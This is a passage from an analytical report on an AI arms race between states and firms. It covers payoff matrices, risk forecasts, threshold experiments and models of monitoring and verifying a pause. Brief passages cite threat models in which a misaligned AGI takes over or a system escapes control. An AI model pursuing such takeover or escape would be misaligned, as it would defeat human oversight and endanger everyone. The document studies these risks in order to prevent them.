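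They present four payoff matrices, each adding a belief to the one before. The game is symmetrical, so one row is enough to show what a state gets in each outcome.

| Belief added | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe likelier | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
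| Cooperation reduces the dangers | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual racing is worth less than 2 because AI could cause a catastrophe in several separate ways. An AGI with the wrong aims might take over, a small group might misuse an obedient one, or a state might start a war to stop its rival from building AGI first. Rapid disruption might also break down societies, and competition might push people to gradually hand power to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

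These arguments lower the value of mutual racing to 1, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Racing still gives a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Governments could therefore accept that an arms race would be terrible for everyone and still join it.

Analysis can also give states reason to doubt that winning the AI race would let them dominate others. Domination may require a large lead. For example, an AI at level 30 on some scale of capability might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one just behind it. Rivals can keep the gap small by stealing model weights or sabotaging data centres. A leader whose systems improve very quickly may also lose control of them, in which case no state would dominate. According to an essay published by Lawfare, racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they quickly copy and reverse-engineer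 advances in AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

A state has a reason to stop racing only in the last row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation can limit the dangers and may make military escalation less likely. This turns the race into an assurance game. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one third.

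The conclusion therefore depends on whether mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Raising the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 would be enough, even with every other entry as in the top row. Lowering the lone racer's payoff to 3 would only produce a tie. The extra danger of mutual racing cannot change the type of game, but it reduces the trust needed for restraint. If mutual racing were still worth 2 in the final matrix, *p* would have to exceed one half for restraint to be the better choice.

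A sceptic will object most to the payoff of 5. It includes the benefits of shared safety rules, verification and enforcement, and the dispute is about whether states can achieve these. The entry is legitimate because a payoff measures how good an outcome would be, not how likely it is. But a government choosing today has to discount that payoff by the chance that cooperation fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not try to estimate that chance, and they acknowledge that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist.

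They could have strengthened other parts of their case. A state can lose control of its AI even when no rival is racing, so the dangers they describe should also reduce the payoff for racing alone. They also observe in a footnote that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI did not let the winner dominate, yet they still give a state that holds back alone a payoff of 0.

Only the order of the payoffs in the matrices is meaningful, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say. Changing the payoff for holding back alone to −10 would preserve that order, but a state would then need to be about 85 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The matrices can therefore show that trust might be enough, but not how much trust is needed.

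Racing also remains the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. A state's conduct affects its rival's beliefs, and racing may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless. They are more confident of this effect than of the payoffs in their matrices. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. If they were right, believing that a race was under way could help start one. They conclude that cooperation is "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race.

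### Governments disagree about how much AI matters

Sceptics also accept that beliefs matter. Leicht argues that governments with different views of AI's importance will differ on how seriously to take negotiations, which issues to put first and what to give up. His main example is the diffusion framework, an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best AI chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht would have expected governments that understood the stakes to respond with threats, counter-offers and top-level meetings. He saw little of this and concluded that their diplomats were "not remotely aware" of developments in AI. The muted public reaction could have other causes, such as private talks or a guess that the plan would not last, so the case is suggestive at best.

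He has better evidence that beliefs affect bargains in the history of the EU's AI Act. Officials began it as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over and judged the text by its effect on the economy and security. They had little reason to trust compromises that junior officials had reached with other priorities in mind, and the law almost failed. The change in beliefs altered the incentives, but it made agreement harder.

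In *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (Foreign Policy, 2026), Sarosh Nagar puts more weight on beliefs. Most countries have called for some kind of international cooperation on AI, yet the commitments made at summits remain voluntary. Nagar accepts that different interests and values partly explain this, but thinks most writers overlook disagreement about the technology itself. Some people use "AI" to mean chatbots, others superintelligence, and others ordinary statistical software. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to using the word "vehicle" for every form of transport.

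Clearer definitions would help with that, but people disagree more deeply about how much AI will change society and how soon. Acemoglu, the economist who explained why rulers block reforms that would enrich their countries, expects AI to have a "nontrivial but modest" economic effect spread over decades. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects it to transform almost every part of society within a very short time. A government that agrees with Acemoglu has little reason to accept intrusive inspections, but one that agrees with Amodei may think they are essential.

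This disagreement is an analytic obstacle only if better evidence would settle it. Acemoglu and Amodei are both well informed and still disagree. Forecasts can resolve such disputes only if people trust the forecaster, and Chatham House describes falling trust in governments, scientific institutions and the media. It also notes that developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do. A more accurate report would change little if each side dismissed the institution that wrote it. One response is to have rivals produce the evidence together. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* calls a shared scientific picture an important first step towards collective action, citing the experience with climate change. Britain led twenty-eight countries and the EU in launching an international scientific report on AI for this purpose.

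Beliefs also include stories about what a country is doing and why. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) find that differing narratives in the United States, China and the EU lead to policies that clash and hinder cooperation. Even a single government may hold inconsistent views. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts two ideas, that humanity must work together to slow AI down and that a nation must outrun its enemy, and observes that many of the big players want to believe both. A government that wants to believe both has no settled payoffs for an analyst to discover, and its decision may depend on which story dominates at the time.

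GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks while they compete over chips, supply chains and standards. If so, differing beliefs about those risks now explain less of why there is no treaty, and the other obstacles sceptics cite must explain more.

### Preparing for a change in incentives

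A middle position between the sceptics and the advocates is that analysis is of little use until events shift the parties' incentives, but then matters a great deal. Leicht expects governments to agree only in reaction to something, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or a race that has become too burdensome for its leaders. Heads of government would then negotiate at last-minute summits, supported by hastily assembled advisers. He thinks this is dangerous, and writes that at Versailles in 1919 leaders sidelined experts whose ideas did not fit the political appetite for punishing Germany.

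He therefore wants workable proposals "in the drawer" before a crisis comes. They should be narrow enough for exhausted leaders to adopt at two in the morning, and modular, so that a government can accept one part and refuse another. He also wants officials in countries such as Switzerland, Qatar and India to learn about AI now, since these countries could supply mediators and neutral ground.

Chatham House likewise links the quality of post-crisis rules to earlier preparation. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The draft let them finish sooner once they were willing, though it did not make them willing. Drafters preparing an AI treaty this way would settle its scope, main obligations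 and handling of violations in advance, and leave other parts adjustable to fit the crisis.

Drafting an agreement in advance can look useless for years even if it makes a good agreement much more likely. Let *w* be the chance that a political opening comes within a decade, and let *g* be the chance that governments use it to make a good agreement. The chance of a good agreement is then *w* × *g*. If *w* is 20 per cent and a ready draft raises *g* from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises from 2 to 10 per cent, but the draft would still go unused in most decades. If *w* is zero, the draft is worth nothing. Failed negotiations today are therefore weak evidence against preparing, although they are reasonable evidence that *w* is small.

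Forethought hopes for more than this, because its forecasting and verification tools could raise *w* as well as *g*. Leicht and Chatham House rely on events to create the opening, and those events may take too long to arrive. An accident that damages one country can lead to a treaty, but if a rival has already gained a decisive lead or an AI system has escaped control, there may be nobody able to negotiate one. The middle position works best for dangers that can be noticed before they become irreversible.

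### How the same tools could do harm

Forethought concedes that better coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. People plotting a coup also have a coordination problem, because each must trust the others not to back out or inform on them. A system that found terms every plotter would accept and checked that each kept to them would solve this problem as well for a coup as for a treaty.

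Another danger is that states can use commitment tools to bind themselves to threats as well as promises. A state might program a system to attack a rival's power grid unless the rival hands over its best AI models, and remove its own ability to cancel the order. The rival would then have to take the threat seriously, even though carrying it out would hurt both sides. Each state would want to commit itself before the other did, which is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn of a race to extort. Even binding agreements that everyone accepts can do damage if they lock in a choice before humanity is wise enough to make it well.

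Deterrence has a related weakness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal under which states would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. The threat works only if every important government believes that its rivals would act. A government that missed or doubted the threat might press ahead and provoke an attack, and one that wrongly suspected a hidden project might fire missiles at a data centre. They therefore leave open whether states should pursue deterrence. They are more confident about cooperation, but accept that many forms of verification could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and that more efficient algorithms may make powerful AI harder to monitor.

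## Whether clearer forecasts of risk turn racing into restraint

A forecast of disaster can slow a race only if it lowers the value of racing more than it lowers the value of restraint. The illustrative payoffs of 10, 6, 4 and 1 at the start of this report did not account for disaster. Suppose each outcome carries some risk of a catastrophe that leaves both states with nothing. Each outcome is then worth its payoff multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

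### How much risk it takes

The table gives the value of each outcome to one state under a lower and a higher forecast.

| Outcome | Payoff if no disaster | Lower forecast: risk | Value | Higher forecast: risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 | 30% | 7.0 | 45% | 5.5 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 5% | 5.7 | 5% | 5.7 |
| Both race | 4 | 35% | 2.6 | 50% | 2.0 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 30% | 0.7 | 45% | 0.55 |

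Under the lower forecast, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 7 instead of 5.7 by racing against a restrained rival, and 2.6 instead of 0.7 by racing against one that races. Both states therefore race, although they know that this brings a 35 per cent chance of ruin. Under the higher forecast, a state facing a restrained rival gets 5.7 by holding back and 5.5 by racing, so the game becomes an assurance game. Mutual racing remains possible, because a state that expects its rival to race still gets 2.0 by racing and only 0.55 by holding back.

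If *q* is the risk when one side races, racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint when 10(1 − *q*) = 5.7, so *q* is 43 per cent. Above that level, each government does better by showing restraint if the other does too. A forecaster who persuaded both governments to raise their estimate from 10 to 40 per cent would have corrected a huge error without changing what either does, while a further rise to 44 per cent would change their incentives.

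Even with the higher forecast, a state should hold back only if it is at least 88 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the risk rose to 60 per cent with one racer and 65 per cent with two, it would need to be only 37 per cent sure. Assuming that a second racer always adds five percentage points to the risk, racing remains the best reply to a racing rival until the risk from one racer passes 93 per cent.

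The result depends heavily on that assumption. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models the decision to let AI systems improve themselves as a button that each of two players can press. If the risks from two presses add up, a moderate risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high one makes pressing a bad choice even for a selfish player. If the second press adds no risk, the same high figure produces a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. In the table above, the second racer adds little risk, so a player has little to lose by joining once the rival has started. If each racer instead added 41 points to the initial 5 per cent, the risk would be 46 per cent with one racer and 87 per cent with two. Holding back while the rival raced would then be worth 0.54 and joining the race 0.52, so restraint would be better whatever the rival did. Forecasters could therefore help by working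 out whether a second project adds to the danger or one careless project is already enough to ruin everyone.

The 43 per cent figure also depends on how bad each side thinks a disaster would be. If both count it as −10 instead of 0, the switching point falls to 24 per cent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a risk of only 10 per cent. In its example, winning is worth at most 1.5, and an agreement is stable unless a cheater has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning the race. This matches a simple calculation in which cooperation is worth 1 and both defeat and disaster are worth 0, since 0.74 × 1.5 × 0.9 is about 1. With no risk of disaster, the same calculation gives a threshold of 67 per cent. Most of the stability therefore comes from doubt about whether cheating would succeed, so in this example a forecast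 of who would win might matter more than a forecast of disaster.

### When only one side believes the forecast

Suppose state A accepts the higher forecast and state B the lower one. B does better by racing, whatever A does. If A knows this, it compares 2.0 for racing with 0.55 for holding back, and races as well. A's better information changes which outcome it prefers but not what it does. If A wrongly assumes that B has also accepted the higher forecast, it may hold back alone and get the worst outcome.

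A government that learns of a serious danger therefore has a reason to share the evidence with its rival. If B accepted the higher forecast and both then held back, A would get 5.7 instead of 2.0. But B has reason to be suspicious, because if the true risk were low, A could gain even more by frightening B into stopping and then racing alone, getting 7 instead of 2.6. B therefore needs evidence that it can check for itself.

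Some sceptics think that even a shared belief in the risk would not produce restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that universal acceleration is the only stable outcome of AI development, even when everyone takes catastrophic risk into account. This is partly because leaders see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible future one, so leaders who fear risk would avoid the certain loss first. This is psychologically plausible, but it cannot hold for every level of risk. With the payoffs above, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint once the risk passes 43 per cent, unless leaders discount a future disaster so heavily that its probability hardly matters to them.

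### Two firms and a safety level that rises over time

In the table, each side chooses only once, whereas AI companies can change speed at any time and respond to what their rivals release. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two such companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety level, which represents alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is above this level, and a larger gap may make it more likely. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

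A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of a race as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety level worth as much as it is under the actual, changing rate. The firms' behavior depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

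Firms pace when they rise together with the safety level. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth outweighs the danger, so both firms prefer a joint race to joint pacing. Either firm can also secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last.

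The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its own extra growth but still faces its rival's. Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races, so either outcome is possible, as in an assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, a leading firm gains by staying at the safety level for a while even if its rival races, so pacing is stable and always racing no longer is.

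One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets *g* at one half, *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and firms' discount rate at 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. The table applies their formulas to three constant hazards and gives each value as a multiple of a firm's current rate of profit.

| Hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Stable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
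| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing |

The units of time are arbitrary, so these hazards are not estimates for real AI, but they illustrate what a forecast could achieve if firms believed it. Raising both firms' estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 would make pacing possible, and raising it to 1.2 would also make racing unstable. Lowering it would have the opposite effect. In the first row, the firms prefer to race, so neither trust nor a mediator would help. But they count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

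A forecast can also come too late. Systems already above the safety level remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If safety is far enough behind, the leader in this model prefers to keep racing forever, even when pacing would have been stable if it had started earlier.

Secrecy weakens restraint further. Companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm that has promised to pace can race unseen and build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then starts to race. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09, so firms that are more worried can tolerate almost seven times as much delay. Pacing fails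 at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if it is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, openness about internal progress could help pacing survive, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

The players in this model are firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not develop the idea. A government may value military superiority in ways that a profit formula doesn't capture, and it may never reveal a project the way a company reveals a product. The two firms in the model also agree on the hazard from the start, whereas forecasters would have to bring about that agreement.

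### Known and unknown danger points

Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which know exactly where the safety level is, real developers do not know at what capability an AI system becomes catastrophic. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They were studying climate change but did not tell the participants, and their design fits any danger that begins at a threshold.

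Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany took part in groups of ten. Each student could give up to twenty poker chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to give, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost a larger sum (€15 in the simplest version). Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

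In some groups, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or fifteen each. A student who withheld a €1 chip from a group that would otherwise just reach 150 saved €1 and lost €15, so contributing was the best choice for anyone who expected the others to contribute. In other groups, uncertainty about the threshold turned this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after the students had contributed. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A €1 chip therefore gained the student who contributed it only €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the usual €0.05, but it gained the whole group €2.

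| What the group knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In each of the two failures with a known threshold, one student gave far less than pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt cooperation. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets on average than when it was known, but 82 per cent of them then gave less than they had pledged. They had used their pledges to encourage others. A shared belief that a disaster would be terrible was therefore not enough to produce restraint, because the groups also needed to know the threshold.

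A better forecast would normally narrow the range rather than give an exact figure. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested five ranges with 500 students, using ten groups per range. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than the loss from disaster divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which here is €15 ÷ €0.95, or about 16 chips.

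| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the six other groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. In the 140–160 version, every group suffered the disaster. Science that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have removed four-fifths of the uncertainty without saving any group, although students kept more of their pledges. Narrowing it further, to 10, did change the result. The results for the exact threshold and for the widest range match those of the 2012 study, so the two experiments may share some groups and should not count as fully independent evidence.

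Both sides can use these results. Advocates of better analysis can point out that information turned near-certain failure into frequent success, with no change in what the students wanted or in anyone's power to punish. Sceptics can answer that the forecast had to be accurate to within about 5 per cent. Barrett and Dannenberg expect climate science to fall short of that accuracy, and recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions that protect the ozone treaty.

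Experiments on student groups can show that changing the information people have is enough to change how much otherwise similar people cooperate, but not how large the effect would be among states. The students had equal resources, answered to no parliament or army, and risked about €15. More importantly, a student who cheated saved a few euros but gained no power over the others, whereas a state that broke an AI agreement might gain a lasting advantage. The students also had no reason to doubt the threshold, because the experimenters announced it. States might do better than students in some respects, because they have years to negotiate and can punish each other. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which kinds of uncertainty obstruct agreement than about the chances of any treaty.

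### A race in which higher risk did not slow people down

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment closer to an AI race. The experiment paired people online as rival companies, with 338 participants in the main analysis. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

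A player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing a maximum of 90 per cent would behave more safely than those facing 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

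The opponent's conduct predicted players' choices better. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and those who fell behind tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn that this does not prove cause and effect.

The rules of the game may partly explain why risk had a weak effect. Races lasted nine rounds on average. In a race of that length, a player with a maximum risk of 90 per cent who chose unsafe development just once would face a 10 per cent chance of a setback. If the rival always played safe, this one choice would win the whole prize instead of half. A warning that reckless racing is almost always fatal does not deter a player who plans to be only slightly more reckless than the rival. AI companies could face the same temptation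 to skip one test or shorten one review.

The experiment doesn't show that governments would ignore a shared catastrophe, because a setback destroyed only the winnings of the player who had taken the risk. Players therefore had no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that it might help the rival win the prize, whereas an escaped AI system could harm both countries.

### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

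Besides forecasts of disaster, governments want to know how far their rivals have got, and that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each have some capability and choose how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left builds the first powerful AI, and its level of safety is the probability that the project avoids disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

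The danger depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. With two teams at maximum enmity, and capability spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model gives no risk when neither team knows even its own capability. The risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both teams know both. If two teams find that they are almost level, a small cut in safety can decide the race, so both make cuts. If one finds that it is far ahead, it can be careful and still win. When both teams are fully informed, the extra risk from near-ties is greater than the reduction in risk from large gaps.

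Lower enmity can reverse the result, so that knowing each other's capability reduces the risk. If enmity is half its maximum and capability runs only from 0 to 1, the risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they also know each other's. The risk is still lowest when teams know neither, but governments cannot make themselves ignorant of their own capability.

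*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the higher score always wins by adding luck to the model. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance is likely to bring victory. In the model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one simulation with strong enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Openness makes less decisive races safer because nearly equal rivals gain little by cutting corners, and states that learn they are far apart compete less.

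The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss suggest the same two effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that Moscow was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information in 1957 might have prevented some of the race, but the later correction did not stop it, and the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965. Better information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Washington learned that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and a neglected American programme became urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are not a test of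 it.

A forecasting system for AI could likewise calm a race or speed it up, depending on how close the rivals turned out to be.

### Forecasts of a large prize

A forecast of powerful AI describes an opportunity as well as a danger. Suppose analysts convince both governments that racing alone carries a 45 per cent risk and that winning is worth 15 instead of 10. Racing alone is then worth 15 × 0.55 = 8.25, above the 5.7 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Restraint would be the better response to the other government's restraint only if the risk exceeded 62 per cent. A report that raised both estimates could make governments more determined to win as well as more alarmed.

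The first atomic bomb is a historical parallel, since work on it sped up after forecasts became clearer. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb was possible and about how long it would take. American spending then rose steeply, and by 1944 the project accounted for 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output. The team went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had found improbable. The war explains much of this urgency, so the case doesn't show how much the clearer forecast contributed. Other information might have slowed the work. Albert Einstein later wrote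 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Roussel and colleagues find a similar effect in their model of a moratorium on superintelligence. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and they measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a race where the winner takes everything, their formulas give the following thresholds.

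| Uncertainty about the technology | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 times the value of winning | 8.9 times |
| Moderate | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

Under low uncertainty, losing control must therefore be twice as bad before mutual restraint becomes attractive. Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. Their equations support a slightly different conclusion, because they assume that one state always wins and are uncertain only about how much luck decides the winner. The result is close to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that decisive races are more dangerous. A forecast that superintelligence is feasible would encourage racing if it also convinced governments that a small lead would be enough to win.

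### Whether governments would believe the forecast

All these models assume that the players accept the figures, but experts on AI disagree about them. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, published in 2025, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. Roussel and colleagues use 15 per cent in their model, but acknowledge that such surveys involve serious uncertainty.

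A government could find an expert to support almost any policy within that spread. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 per cent under mutual restraint. If racing alone raises it to 10 per cent, a state with the payoffs above should prefer restraint only if it considers a disaster more than 6.6 times as bad as winning alone is good. If racing raises it to 15 per cent, the threshold falls to 2.8 times. Analysts can judge which estimate is better, but how bad a government considers the end of its country or of humanity depends on its aims.

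Experts also disagree about timing. Acemoglu expects slower change than Amodei does. A government that accepts Acemoglu's forecast can reasonably wait for more evidence before giving anything up. One that accepts Amodei's may conclude that waiting would leave no time to negotiate, or that a short sprint would win the race.

Some of this disagreement might shrink if forecasters asked experts for the two estimates negotiators need, the risk if both sides race and the risk if both hold back. Surveys usually ask how likely a catastrophe is overall, so an expert's answer already includes a guess about whether countries will cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that the risk without cooperation is presumably higher than the overall figure. One expert might put the overall risk at 20 per cent because she thinks restraint would fail to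 prevent most disasters, which gives negotiators little reason to sign an agreement. Another might put it at 10 per cent because she expects countries to cooperate, yet believe that an uncontrolled race would probably end in catastrophe. The second expert's forecast is the stronger argument for an agreement, even though her overall figure is lower.

Separate estimates would still be hard to check, because nobody has seen either a full race to superintelligence or a lasting pause. Weather forecasters earn trust by being right about thousands of ordinary days. AI forecasters can build a similar record on smaller questions, such as when a model will pass a given test, but that would be only indirect evidence that they can judge a catastrophe that has never happened. The students in Magdeburg could act on a known threshold because they trusted the people who announced it, but a government given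 an equally precise figure for AI would want to know how anyone could have measured it.

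## Whether cheaper verification makes agreements affordable

Two governments don't have to agree on an exact probability of disaster if each can check that the other is holding back. Under the lower forecast in the last section, a state gets 7 if it races while its rival holds back, 5.7 if both hold back and 2.6 if both race. Once they sign an agreement, a state that breaks it undetected gets the 7. Each side would therefore like to cheat, but both are far better off with a working agreement than with none.

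### The chance of detection and the price of monitoring

Let *d* be the chance that a state discovers its rival's breakout in time to respond by racing too. Cheating then has an expected value of 7(1 − *d*) + 2.6*d*, which is no better than the 5.7 from complying once *d* reaches (7 − 5.7)/(7 − 2.6), or about 30 per cent. Inspectors could miss two breakouts in three and still deter cheating, because a successful breakout gains only 1.3 over compliance, while one discovered in time loses 3.1. The threat to respond is also believable, because a state that discovers a breakout gets 2.6 by racing and only 0.7 by continuing to hold back.

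Monitoring must also be worth its price. Before the cost of monitoring, restraint is worth 5.7 to each side, compared with 2.6 without an agreement, so neither will pay more than 3.1 for monitoring. Suppose a system that catches 30 per cent of breakouts costs each side 4. Restraint is then worth only 1.7, and both prefer to race. If engineers find a way to build the same system for 2, restraint is worth 3.7 and both can sign. The price was an analytic obstacle, because a better design removed it without changing either government's aims or its estimate of the danger.

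The forecast risk of disaster affects both limits. With no risk, the payoffs would be the original 10, 6 and 4, so inspectors would have to catch 67 per cent of breakouts and each side would pay at most 2 for their work. Under the higher forecast, no state would want to cheat on a restrained rival, and monitoring would only have to reassure each side that the other understood this. Governments therefore need less verification when they are more afraid of disaster, and verification can support an agreement between governments that aren't afraid enough to hold back without it.

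### How long a pause could last

Inspectors have to detect a breakout before it succeeds, and the time they have may change while the agreement is in force. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. At each review date, the leader proposes an amount of monitoring. If the follower accepts, both pay for it in advance, and each then decides privately whether to comply.

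Evidence of a breakout turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. It is useful only if it arrives within the response window, *w*, before the breakout becomes decisive. The chance of timely detection is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so if the window is half as long, monitoring must double to keep the same chance.

Let *T* be the value of an undetected breakout, *C* the value of cooperation before paying for monitoring, *R* the value of a race, and *η* the cost of each unit of monitoring. Cooperation is possible if, for both countries,

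ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

The left side of the condition is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and the right side is the most that a country will buy. In Gan's main example, *T* is 3.2, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1 and *η* is 27. Deterring a breakout then requires at least a 32 per cent chance of detection, close to the 30 per cent above, and each country will spend up to 1.5 on monitoring. With these values, the condition holds only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

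At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind, but the leader has 12 months to respond to a secret advance. The leader has this extra time because the follower makes about 81 per cent of its early progress by copying the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less to copy and must rely mostly on its own research, which is slower.

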